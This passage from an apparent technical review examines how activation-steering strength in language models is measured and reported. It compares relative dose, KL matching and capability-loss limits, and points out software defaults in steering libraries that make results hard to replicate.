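The difference must come from what later layers add, which is smaller relative to a longer residual stream. If strong steering makes these layers produce bad outputs, a longer stream would dilute those outputs. Extreme lengthening would leave later layers with almost no influence, so the benefit presumably reverses eventually. The experiment stopped at 20%.

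Another comparison complicates the case for length. Plain and renormalized addition also give each token the same direction and differ only in length, yet their perplexities stayed close. This may be because of the huge activations at the start of a text. Adding a fixed vector barely turns them, but methods that set a target score or a fixed angle turn them as far as that setting requires. This could also help explain why, at high strengths, rotation by a fixed angle raised perplexity far more than renormalized addition, although both preserve length and had the same average score.

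Angle and length don't fully describe a steered activation. When Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed but rotated the remaining part of the activation sideways by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by another 22% to 23%. All six methods avoid this sideways movement, so angle and length are enough to describe what they do to a given token. A method that rotates in some other plane would need more than these two numbers.

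### The same angle in two models

The same angle disturbed the largest model far more than the average one. These are the relative perplexities for rotation at the original length.

| Target score (γ) | Average of all models | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 19.2 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 453.1 |

If the average weights every model equally, the other six had a mean of about 6.1 at γ = 0.5, less than a third of the 70B model's value. Equal scores therefore didn't mean equal disturbance, even with length and relative depth held constant. They might still have meant equal movement toward the concept, but Aparin and Gaintseva don't tabulate the 70B model's gains separately.

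Width is one reason to expect a difference. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.022 for Llama-3.2-1B (2,048 dimensions) and 0.011 for Llama-3.1-70B (8,192 dimensions). A score of 0.1 is therefore 4.5 standard deviations from zero in the small model and 9 in the large one. Real activations are far from random, though, so it would be better to measure scores against their spread on ordinary text.

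That spread depends on how closely a model's activations point in the same direction. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of activations in models from several families. It was 0.86 in BLOOM-560M and 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. If the average cosine is m, the variance of any concept score across those activations is at most 1 − m. The standard deviation is then at most 0.37 in the BLOOM model and about 0.10 in the Qwen model. If natural scores center on zero, a target of 0.3 could be within the ordinary range in the BLOOM model but would be at least about three standard deviations from zero in the Qwen model.

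Natural scores may not center on zero either. If the steering direction overlaps with the direction that a model's activations share, every token starts with a positive or negative score. Suppose the typical score is 0.2 in one model and −0.2 in another. Raising both to 0.3 requires turning the activations by 6 degrees in the first model and 29 in the second. Turning both by the same number of degrees would remove this difference, but not the difference in spread.

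Aparin and Gaintseva used the same four targets in every model and didn't scale them to each model's natural scores, so their results can't show whether scaling would make the 70B model's results match the others'. Holmström and colleagues measured different models and weren't studying steering, so their figures show only that the problem could be large.

Results from the other rotation methods also vary between models. Vu and Nguyen rotated six models through a full circle. The models with 7 billion or more parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, while the two 3B models were often incoherent over wide ranges of angles. Steering had the weakest effect on Gemma-2-9B-it. The share of the activation in the plane of rotation may have differed between models, so these aren't comparisons at equal concept scores.

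When Dalili and colleagues used You and colleagues' method to make text less toxic, perplexity rose from 18.6 to 23.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, but from 22.2 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. They selected the best of several strengths for methods like this one, so the angles may have differed between the two models. Their own rotation method still had to be tuned by model, even though its unit does not depend on activation norms. In tests on unrelated tasks, they set its main strength parameter to 0.65 on Llama and Mistral but 0.4 on Qwen.

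Aparin and Gaintseva steered every model at one layer, 75% of the way through, and list this among their limitations. Wu and colleagues found that a single relative depth can suit some models much better than others, so part of the 70B model's sensitivity could come from the choice of layer. Depth should also change the effect of the activation's length. After the last block, the final normalization would cancel any scaling of the activation. Earlier in the model, more layers add to the stream after steering, so the 20% increase could help more or less than it did at 75% depth.

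## Four models compared by layer and by loss of capability

The same relative steering strength can have different effects at early and late layers. After steering, the remaining layers keep adding to the residual stream, so the steering vector becomes a smaller share of it. Those layers may also amplify or counteract the vector's effect. Raj compared four models by finding the best layer for each behavior and then limiting how much steering could reduce capability. With such a limit, researchers can choose a strength without measuring any vector's length.

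### How a push shrinks on the way to the output

Suppose a researcher steers at layer ℓ with a relative dose of η, and the residual norm there is r_ℓ. The injected norm is η · r_ℓ. If later layers leave the push untouched, it has the same length at the last layer, where the residual norm is r_L. Its share of the final stream is therefore

η_last = η · r_ℓ / r_L

If the residual norm of a 48-block model grows by 4.5% per block, the rate reported for GPT2-XL, it grows 4.9-fold from block 12 to the output but only 1.7-fold from block 36. A steering vector with a relative dose of 0.5, or half the residual norm where it is added, therefore ends up at about 0.10 of the final norm when added after block 12 and about 0.29 when added after block 36. Equal relative doses at these two layers differ almost threefold at the output, while equal injected norms would end up as equal shares of the final norm.

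This calculation leaves out how the later blocks respond to the push. One omitted difference is that 36 blocks can process the early push, but only 12 can process the late one.

Later blocks can also amplify a change to the activation. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), the changes started with a norm of 5.0. By the last layer, changes to the activation's direction had grown to 123.8 and changes to its length had grown to 38.9. If the norm of the residual stream grew eightfold over the same layers, the changes to direction would have tripled relative to the stream, while the changes to length would have stayed roughly the same relative to it.

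In other models, later layers counteract the steering. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage, and steers their internal estimate of how far the refinement has progressed. After steering at layer 6, probes in the final blocks gave nearly the same readings as without steering, which helps explain why steering at early layers had shown no effect. The correction was less effective when steering toward extreme values, so the effect of stronger steering might persist even where that of weaker steering disappears.

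The shift caused by a steering vector can also change direction as it passes through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares steering vectors trained at different layers to improve reasoning. The shift caused by an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Even if the shift's length were known at every layer, it would be the length of a vector pointing in a different direction from the one the researchers added.

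### The best layers in four models

Raj steered four instruction-tuned models toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. To choose a layer for each behavior, Raj first tried coefficients of −1 and 1 at every layer and measured how much they changed the model's preference between two answers. Raj then tested nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the most promising layer and its neighbors.

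| Model | Blocks | Best layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

On the three models with 32 blocks, layer 13 was best in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behavior. Qwen2.5's best layers all fell outside the other models' range, so comparing the models at a single fraction of depth would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

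The first round of the search may have selected some layers partly because they were steered more strongly relative to their residual norm. A coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as the average difference of means at that layer, and this length can be a different share of the residual norm at each layer. The finer search could compensate for these differences only among the nine layers it covered.

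In a separate experiment, Raj kept the relative dose at 0.20 and varied only the depth. He steered toward one behavior and measured the effect on each of the other six, at seven depths in all four models. The average absolute effect was 0.036 on a probability scale at a depth of 0.42, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In a model with 32 blocks, the neighboring depths were only two or three layers away, so a small change of layer could change the effect by more than a factor of two at the same dose.

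After that point, later pushes had smaller effects. Dilution alone would predict the opposite, because at equal relative doses a later push keeps a larger share of the final stream. How the later layers process the push evidently matters more than dilution.

This experiment measured side effects on other behaviors, so the intended effects may peak at other layers. The figures are averages over four models, and Qwen2.5's best layers were much later than 0.42. The cosine between two behaviors' steering vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of one on the other, but the size of the cosine had almost no correlation (0.04) with the size of the effect.

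### Concepts that a probe can read but steering doesn't change

A layer can contain information about a concept without being a good layer for steering that concept. Billa trained probes on Gemma-2-2B to tell which prompts had a particular answer, such as "November" for the next month in a sequence. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect on the answer's probability. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability by 0.4 percentage points, while steering at the best layer raised it by 35 points.

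Billa argues that a probe with 2,304 inputs can separate two groups almost anywhere. The accuracy was measured on prompts held out of training, so the activations must contain real information about the groups. But that information could be as simple as which words appear in the prompt, and later layers may not use it in the way steering requires.

The logit lens was a better guide. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an earlier activation to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. On Gemma-2-2B, the lens never gave the correct answer before layer 16, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24 of 26. Across layers, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect. Both rise with depth, which explains part of this correlation, but a pooled correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number.

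When Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris at layer 13, the middle layer, the completions were identical to the unsteered ones. At layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". The vectors were raw differences of means, so the relative dose changed with the layer. Steering at layer 13 failed at the strength tested, but larger coefficients, which Billa did not test there, might have worked.

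The results still look very different from Raj's, where middle layers were best for three of the four models. The different tasks probably explain much of this. Billa measured the probability of one factual word, which steering at a late layer can raise almost directly, while Raj measured choices between an answer that showed a behavior and one that avoided it. Billa could also steer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from refusal at layers from the middle of the model onward.

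*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also reports that the useful layers depend strongly on the concept, so testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable. In the Qwen3 study, all five models did best at 80% of their depth, but that study used a different set of concepts. A fraction of depth, like a relative dose, is therefore not a universal setting.

### The most steering within a loss limit

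Researchers can match steering by how much capability the model loses rather than by steering strength. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the accuracy a model could lose on each of three tests: MMLU, science questions from ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. At each behavior's best layer, Raj chose the coefficient that changed the behavior most while staying within the limit on all three tests.

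For each benchmark, Raj calculated a confidence interval for the change in accuracy and required the lower end of the worst interval to stay within the limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. This is stricter than applying the same limit to the average loss. If no coefficient both met the limit and improved the behavior, Raj left the model unsteered.

Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them. A setting passed if the behavior still changed in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stayed within the limit, again judged by confidence intervals. Four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions gave 56 combinations.

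| Loss limit | Combinations with steering | Behavior effect held | Capability limit held | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | Not reported | Not reported | 43 (76.8%) |

Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain in the probability of the intended answer was almost the same on new data (0.124) as on the data used for selection (0.125). Most failures at the 1-point limit came from the benchmarks rather than the behavior effects.

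Some of those failures are probably noise. If steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of the confidence interval is still more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at this limit may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. Separating harmful from harmless steering at a 1-point limit would take many more questions.

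Raising the limit on capability loss from 3 to 5 points made little difference. This may be because most useful settings already lowered capability by less than 3 points, or because the largest coefficient tested was 2, so few stronger settings could qualify under the looser limit. At the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings qualified on Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 on Mistral.

Without such a limit, steering can reduce capability much more. In *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), difference-of-means steering lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 71.7 to 59.0 on Gemma-2-9B-it and from 69.7 to 58.8 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. A strength chosen only for its effect on behavior can therefore lower scores by far more than even the 5-point limit allows.

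### Damage that the limit missed

Staying within the 3-point limit on the three protected benchmarks did not guarantee that other abilities were preserved. At the settings chosen for that limit, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the limit. Raj used only 64 problems, so each answer was worth 1.6 points, and the decrease was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. The average loss is still large enough to be a serious concern.

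Perplexity on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) rose by 6.6% on average. The damage generally increased with relative dose, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across all 56 combinations. The ordinary correlation was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model but only 0.63 when Raj pooled the models, which suggests that the same relative dose does more damage in some models than in others. Relative dose seems useful for predicting damage, but the prediction probably has to be calibrated for each model.

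When Raj had Llama 3.1 write whole answers, the text did not end within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts with steering away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 with steering toward hallucination. The protected benchmarks couldn't detect this because they only compare given answers. Steering both toward and away from hallucination also slightly raised the hallucination score of free text, although the vector had worked as intended on two-answer questions.

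Adding more benchmarks helps, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the result. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods on two Gemma models. For each adjustable method, it plotted the effect on the target concept against the average of eleven side effects, across a range of strengths. This avoids choosing a limit such as 1 or 3 points, but the methods ranked differently depending on the side effect considered.

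Under Yang and colleagues' default average, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. They also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. A limit on capability loss can therefore favor a steering direction that happens to help on the chosen tests.

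A limit set in one language may not hold in another. On Gemma-2-2B-it, 11 of 13 methods reduced how well answers addressed the instruction more in the other languages tested than in English.

### What a loss limit can and can't compare

A capability limit is useful because people who use a steered model care whether it still answers questions correctly, and most have no reason to care about the length of an added vector. It doesn't require access to residual norms, and researchers can also use it to compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning, which have no injected norm.

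A limit on capability loss is an imprecise unit of steering strength, because two models can both meet it with different strengths of steering and different amounts of damage. One setting may lower a benchmark score by 0.2 points and another by 2.9, and both satisfy a 3-point limit. If a model already scores near chance on the benchmark, its score can barely fall further, so even very strong steering could pass.

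The tests also take a lot of compute. Testing eight nonzero coefficients on 4,418 selection questions requires 35,344 answers for each model and behavior, or nearly a million for all four models and seven behaviors, not counting any tests on new data.

Another team also can't reconstruct the intervention from a limit such as "at most 3 points", because many combinations of vector, layer and coefficient would satisfy it. Raj therefore reports the coefficient and relative dose alongside each limit.

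### Matching by off-target KL

Measuring disturbance with off-target KL takes less compute. Researchers adjust the coefficient until the average KL on unrelated prompts reaches a target. The KL reflects every change in the next-token probabilities, even one too small to change a benchmark answer.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why they match this quantity instead of the injected norm. For a small push with coefficient c along a vector v, the off-target KL is approximately

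κ ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a small change in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one unit vector and 1 for another. At the same coefficient, the first disturbs the output four times as much, so matching their KL requires half the coefficient for the first vector. Matching by norm would ignore this difference.

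The formula also implies that doubling a small coefficient roughly doubles the change in a behavior score but quadruples the KL. This is a problem for the efficiency measure Billa uses, which divides the change in a token's probability by the KL on unrelated prompts. Weaker steering will tend to look more efficient even if nothing else has changed.

For example, Billa's vector for mammals and birds was about half as long as the one for continents and scored 13.8 against 3.3, a fourfold difference. Dividing by the square root of KL instead would reduce the difference to less than twofold. That correction only works for weak steering, because Luo and colleagues found that the effect per square root of KL wasn't constant over a wider range of strengths.

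### What random directions show at equal KL

Raj used off-target KL to check whether the behavior vectors did more than disturb the model. For each of the 109 settings, Raj adjusted the strength of 20 random directions until their KL on 48 prompts about other behaviors was within 10% of the KL from the original steering. This worked for 94.7% of the directions. The random directions had an average effect of at most 0.014 in any model, compared with 0.124 for the behavior vectors.

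Luo and colleagues found a larger effect from random directions. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and set the KL divergence on neutral prompts to between 0.09 and 0.11 nats for every direction. The behavior vector changed their score, a difference between two answers' logits, by 4.23. Random directions changed it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much.

The two results may be compatible. If any disturbance tends to push a model toward the same answer, steering toward that answer will look like success and steering away from it will look like failure. Raj averaged over both steering directions, which would largely cancel this effect. Luo and colleagues measured one direction at a time in this test, so the effect remains visible.

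They also tested vectors that partly resembled the original, built from the same example pairs after randomly swapping the positive and negative example within each pair. A quarter of these vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and 4 of 320 had a larger effect than the original, all with cosines above 0.8. Among all 960 directions they tested, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the original's effect on average. Direction can therefore still matter a lot at equal KL, but a strong effect at that KL doesn't show that the researchers have found a unique direction for the behavior.

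### When norm and KL give different answers

Whether strength is measured by norm or by KL can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred a group of SAE features from one sentence to another, for instance to make a model prefer "are" over "is". They calculated the feature activations with the SAE's encoder and with a least-squares fit, then tested whether the two resulting interventions had the same effect at equal strength.

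On 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the encoder's push and the least-squares push differed by an average of 0.181 logits when the pushes had equal total norms, and by 0.021 when they had equal KL divergence. In the 175 cases where the encoder's push changed the preferred answer, the least-squares push failed to change it 11 times with equal norms and never with equal KL divergence.

The order was different in a small test on Gemma-2-2B, where the model had to choose between "himself" and "herself". Matching the norm separately at each token position left an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching KL. The two pushes pointed in nearly the same direction, but their lengths varied differently across the tokens, which a single coefficient can't correct even if it produces the right total KL.

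Zhang and colleagues measured KL on the same inputs they used to judge the effect, so matching KL partly matched the effect too. When they excluded the two answer words from the KL, matching still brought the pushes closer together than no rescaling did for "is" and "are", but it moved them further apart for "himself" and "herself". Calibrating on unrelated prompts, as Raj and Luo and colleagues do, avoids this circularity.

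### How far one KL value carries

An average KL can hide which prompts are damaged. An average of 0.1 nats over 48 prompts could mean a KL of 0.1 on every prompt, or 4.8 on one prompt and zero on the rest. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) notes that the ranking of unrelated words can change even when the KL is low, and therefore measures rank changes separately.

The KL target is also somewhat arbitrary. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* compares methods at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token and finds the same ranking at all three, which is better evidence than a result at one value. The paper warns that equal KL doesn't guarantee equally specific effects or equal changes to the residual stream.

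*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) treats KL as a limit instead of a target. At each token, its method uses the largest strength from a list that keeps the KL below a threshold. This protects tokens where a fixed strength would do unusual damage, but no single coefficient describes the intervention, so reproducing it requires the threshold and the list of strengths.

Luo and colleagues write that matched KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". A result at 0.1 nats doesn't predict the result at 0.2, because the simple relationship between KL and the coefficient doesn't extend to behavior at larger strengths. The KL value also depends on the neutral prompts and on the number of tokens included, which was 16 in their main experiment. But another team with the vector, layer and prompts could search for the coefficient again without running any capability benchmarks.

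Luo and colleagues used the same KL range on three models to test whether steering still worked on new factual claims. The intended score rose by 0.37 on Qwen3-14B but fell by 0.13 on Gemma-3-27B, and they found no reliable effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering disturbed all three models about equally on neutral prompts, so a smaller overall disturbance can't explain the differences. A poor choice of layer could explain them, because each model was steered at only one layer.

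## Software defaults and what a replication needs to know

Two teams can take the same vector and coefficient from a paper and still steer a model differently, because their software may rescale the vector, alter the model's weights or add the vector at a different point in the model. Many of these choices are defaults, so the researchers may not know about them.

The formula printed in a paper can differ from the method used. Xenos and colleagues print the usual formula, which adds α times a vector of length 1, but then explain that they scale the vector to a fraction of each token's norm. Implementing the printed formula with α = 0.5 would add a vector of length 0.5. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a residual norm of 772 on Gemma-2-2B-it, so the added vector would be less than 0.1% of that norm instead of 50%.

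### The strength setting on Neuronpedia

Many researchers first try a feature on the Neuronpedia website. Its guide, *Steering*, describes a slider for each feature's strength and a separate "Strength Multiple" that multiplies all the strengths. The guide's sample code sets the strength to 38.5 and the multiplier to 4, so it adds 154 times the feature's vector. A replication that uses only the 38.5 would add a quarter of that amount.

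The number also means something different under each of the site's three methods.

| Method | Effect on the part of the activation along the vector | Strength that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive (the default) | Adds the strength times the vector | 0 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | Multiplies that part by the strength | 1 |
| Projection cap | Stops that part from exceeding the strength | Any value above the current amount |

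Under the projection cap, raising the strength makes the intervention weaker.

Other tools use the site's scale. hitsainet's *Feature Steering*, a guide to one of them, describes the tool's strengths as raw coefficients "compatible with Neuronpedia's scale" and labels 5 to 50 as moderate. That label can't fit every model, because by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements, a strength of 50 with a vector of length 1 is about 6% of the mean norm on Gemma-2-2B-it but 1.4 times the mean norm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

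### Libraries that use the vector's own length

Some libraries treat the vector's length differently across operations. In steerkit, addition uses the vector at the length the user supplies, while clamping first scales it to length 1. Suppose the vector has length 4, the activation's component along it is 3, and the user enters 8. Addition moves the activation by 32, while clamping moves it by 5 to bring the component to 8. Clamping in steerkit sets the component itself, unlike clamping an SAE feature.

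One of psyctl's sample commands uses a strength of 1.5, but a reader can't convert that to the length of the added vector without opening the vector file. By default, sample code from Nous Research adds five times a feature's decoder vector at every position, without normalizing the vector first. If the stored vector has length 0.5, the added vector has length 2.5, not the 5 that a unit vector would give.

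Checking a decoder norm takes one line of code. In *Norms of decoder weights*, sjgerstner checked the norms for Gemma Scope's transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Every norm was within 0.0000003 of 1. sjgerstner hadn't found this in the paper and asked Google whether the team had normalized the weights after training.

### Scaling inside SAELens

An older version of SAELens, an open-source library for training and running SAEs, has three settings for scaling the activations that enter an SAE. The default leaves them unchanged. The second multiplies them all by one constant so that their average norm is √d, where d is the number of entries in each activation vector. The third rescales each token's activation vector separately to a norm of √d. OpenMOSS's SAE library scales activations to an average norm of √d by default. SAEs trained with the two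 libraries' defaults can therefore have different units, unless someone converts them afterwards.

With the third setting, the size of the steering change also depends on how the researcher applies it, because SAELens undoes the rescaling when it decodes. If a token's residual stream vector has norm 772 and 2,304 entries, and the decoder vector has length 1, raising the feature's activation by 10 and decoding moves the residual stream by about 161. Adding 10 times the same decoder vector directly to the residual stream moves it by only 10.

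The older version also applied this setting inconsistently. Its class for running SAEs rescaled an activation before encoding it, but its class for training them rescaled only after computing the encoder's input, which was therefore unaffected. The same weights could give different feature activations in the two classes.

Another function folds the decoder norms into the other weights, giving every decoder vector a length of 1 and adjusting the feature activations to match. Suppose a decoder vector has length 0.5 and the feature's maximum activation is 40. After folding, the maximum is 20. A researcher who clamps the feature in the folded SAE to the old maximum makes its contribution twice as long as intended.

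Clamping results also depend on whether the SAE's error term is on. SAELens' *Usage Guide* describes this optional term, which adds back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the older code it is off by default. Without it, attaching the SAE changes the model even before any steering. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance, the lost part is typically about 0.45 (√0.2) times as long as the activation's distance from the average activation, which could disturb the model as much as the steering does. Templeton and colleagues added the error back, so repeating their method without it would be a different experiment.

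### TransformerLens and the residual norm

The library that loads the model can also change the residual norm. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, "folds LayerNorm and centers weights by default" in its older loader. Folding moves a normalization step's learned gains into the next layer's weights, which doesn't affect the residual stream. Centering subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* page, so it does change the stream.

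In a model with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, centering shortens the activations but leaves the predictions unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. For example, the vector (5, 3, 1, −1) has mean 2 and norm 6, and centering turns it into (3, 1, −1, −3), with norm 4.47. Adding a vector of length 2 is then a relative dose of 0.45 instead of 0.33, although the next layer receives the same numbers either way if the added vector's entries average zero.

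SAELens warns that the default processing may break an SAE, because most SAEs were trained on unprocessed activations. It recommends a loading function that skips this processing. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* also advises users to turn centering off when training. Each SAE's configuration file usually lists the settings used for it.

The defaults also change between versions. TransformerLens 3 keeps the original weights by default and offers a compatibility mode that restores the old behavior. According to its migration guide, the processing options have moved out of the loading function. SAELens changed how it trains and loads SAEs in version 6. A paper that names a library but not its version can leave the residual norm uncertain.

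### One layer number, two places

Neuronpedia's guide uses "layer 20" for two points in the model, one block apart. TransformerLens counts blocks from 0 and gives each one a hook point where the residual stream enters and another where it leaves. The guide's sample code for uploading a vector uses the entry point of layer 20, so the vector acts on the output of block 19. Its sample code for steering with a feature uses a layer 20 Gemma Scope SAE, and those SAEs read the stream where it leaves the block, as SAELens' example for layer 12 shows.

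Hugging Face's software can also cause an off-by-one error, because its list of hidden states begins with the embedding, before any block has run. Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* page therefore specifies that its layer L corresponds to entry L + 1 in the list. A researcher who used entry 15 for layer 15 would get the output of layer 14 instead.

The residual norm usually changes only a little over one block, so this mistake barely affects the relative dose. It may affect the result much more, since Raj found that a small change of layer can matter a lot even at a constant relative dose.

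### Which tokens the vector reaches

Louapre's published code puts each question into Llama's chat template and adds the vector at every prompt position and every generated token. Panickssery and colleagues steer only after the user's prompt. Steering the prompt affects every later token through attention, so the same coefficient may have a larger effect.

On Neuronpedia, a checkbox controls whether the site also steers special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the text or of a turn. Some measurements also exclude the first token. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* leaves it out of the average norms because it behaves differently, and one SAELens example skips it when counting active features.

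The same code for steering "the last position" can have different effects depending on whether the software stores earlier computations. Most text generation uses a cache, so the model processes the prompt once and then one new token at a time. The hook steers each new token, and later tokens read the steered versions from the cache. With the cache off, the model reprocesses the whole text at each step and the hook steers only the newest token, so the earlier ones are no longer steered.

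### Several layers, precision and sampling

Adding a vector at several layers raises the total dose. Suppose a researcher adds the same direction after each of ten consecutive blocks, each time at 0.1 of the norm at that point, in a model whose norm grows by 4.5% per block. If later layers leave the additions untouched, they sum to about 0.83 of the unsteered norm after the tenth block. Reporting this as a dose of 0.1 would be correct for each layer but would understate the total.

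Numerical precision matters most for weak steering. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent numbers only in steps of 0.125. On Gemma-2-2B-it, a norm of 772 spread evenly over 2,304 entries would make each entry about 16, while a steering vector of length 1 has typical entries of about 0.02. Adding 0.02 to 16 in bfloat16 gives 16 again, so rounding can erase much of a very small steering vector. At a strength of 154, the problem is negligible. Precision can also affect the SAE, since SAELens' developers report that SAEs are often hard to train well in bfloat16.

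Sampling settings also use different scales. Neuronpedia's presence penalty is off at 0, whereas the repetition penalty that Louapre set to 1.1 multiplies or divides scores and is off at 1. *AxBench* discussed such a penalty but left it out because it doesn't resemble normal use.

### One conversion from start to finish

Neuronpedia's sample code steers the base version of Gemma-2-2B with feature 3124 of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20, using the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is". The table converts the sample's strength to an injected norm and then to a relative dose.

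| Step | Calculation | Result | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the full coefficient | 38.5 × 4 | 154 | The multiplier |
| 2. Convert to an injected norm | 154 × 1 × 1 | 154 | Decoder norm and input scaling |
| 3. Convert to a relative dose | 154 / r | **Stops here** | Residual norm r for this model, layer and text |

Step 2 works because the code identifies the SAE, and released Gemma Scope SAEs have decoder vectors of length 1 and take raw activations. If the SAE were unnamed, the conversion would stop at step 2. Step 3 fails because the guide doesn't give a residual norm.

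The nearest substitute is the mean norm of 772 from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, which would make the dose about 0.20. They measured the instruction-tuned version at the same layer, using other prompts and a chat template. If ordinary tokens in the base model had half that norm, the dose would be about 0.40. Running the prompt once and recording the norms after block 20 would determine the actual dose.

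Expressing the strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum requires knowing that maximum, which isn't in the code either. The feature's page on Neuronpedia should list it.

For the Eiffel Tower feature, step 2 is the weak point. Louapre's discussion assumes a vector of length 1, but the published code multiplies the loaded vector without first rescaling it to that length.

### How recent papers report strength

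Reporting varies widely even among papers that take strength seriously. The table lists recent studies with at least one gap that affects a conversion.

| Study | Strength as reported | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues (2025) | Raw coefficient | Residual norms |
| Ali and colleagues (2025) | Vector rescaled to the average difference's length | Residual norms |
| Louapre (2025) | SAE coefficient, feature maximum and norms by layer | Measured decoder norm |
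| Ronge and colleagues (2026) | Raw coefficient | Which of two formulas they used |
| Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) | Clamped feature activation | Range of values on Llama |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) | Injected norm and mean residual norm | Mean without first-token outliers |

Several 2026 papers define steering strength relative to the residual norm. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) scale each vector to length 1, then multiply it by a coefficient and by the average norm of the activations in their negative examples. They specify that they steer at the layer's output and that the activations come from response tokens, so an unusually large activation at the start of the prompt can't inflate the average. However, their negative examples are general instructions in one experiment and safe answers in the other, so the same coefficient may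 add vectors of different lengths in the two experiments.

Even when a study uses a well-matched control, a second team needs the norm of the injected vector to reproduce the steering strength. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, injected a direction into Llama that raised a behavior from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of equal norm changed nothing. Because the norms were equal, they can't explain the difference.

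Anthropic's 2024 steering results remain difficult to convert to other units because the feature maxima and model width are missing. Louapre notes that Anthropic also gave the Golden Gate feature's location only as a middle layer. Google's Gemma Scope is easier to work with because anyone can download the weights and measure what the paper omits.

Results that depend on a company's online service may become impossible to repeat. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* carries a notice from February 2026 that the company has deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface. Publishing the vectors would keep such results repeatable.

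### A tool built around relative dose

A small tool called steerbench is the closest thing this literature has to a reporting standard. In *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad uses it to plot behavior against relative dose and to discard settings where the text becomes incoherent. Discarding those settings is important because steering Mistral-7B at layer 2 gave by far the largest change in formality, but the text was repetitive nonsense.

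On Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked at a relative dose of about 0.04 to 0.055 and then fell. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising up to 0.197, the last dose at which the text was coherent. bamdad writes that relative doses transfer between models, while raw coefficients don't. These results support a narrower claim about relative doses, because the best dose for Qwen would be too weak for Llama.

Some of the difference may come from the residual norm used as the denominator. The post doesn't specify which tokens that norm includes. If it includes the first token, the doses would understate the push on ordinary tokens, probably more so on Qwen2.5-7B, where Aparin and Gaintseva found a much larger spread of norms across prompt tokens.

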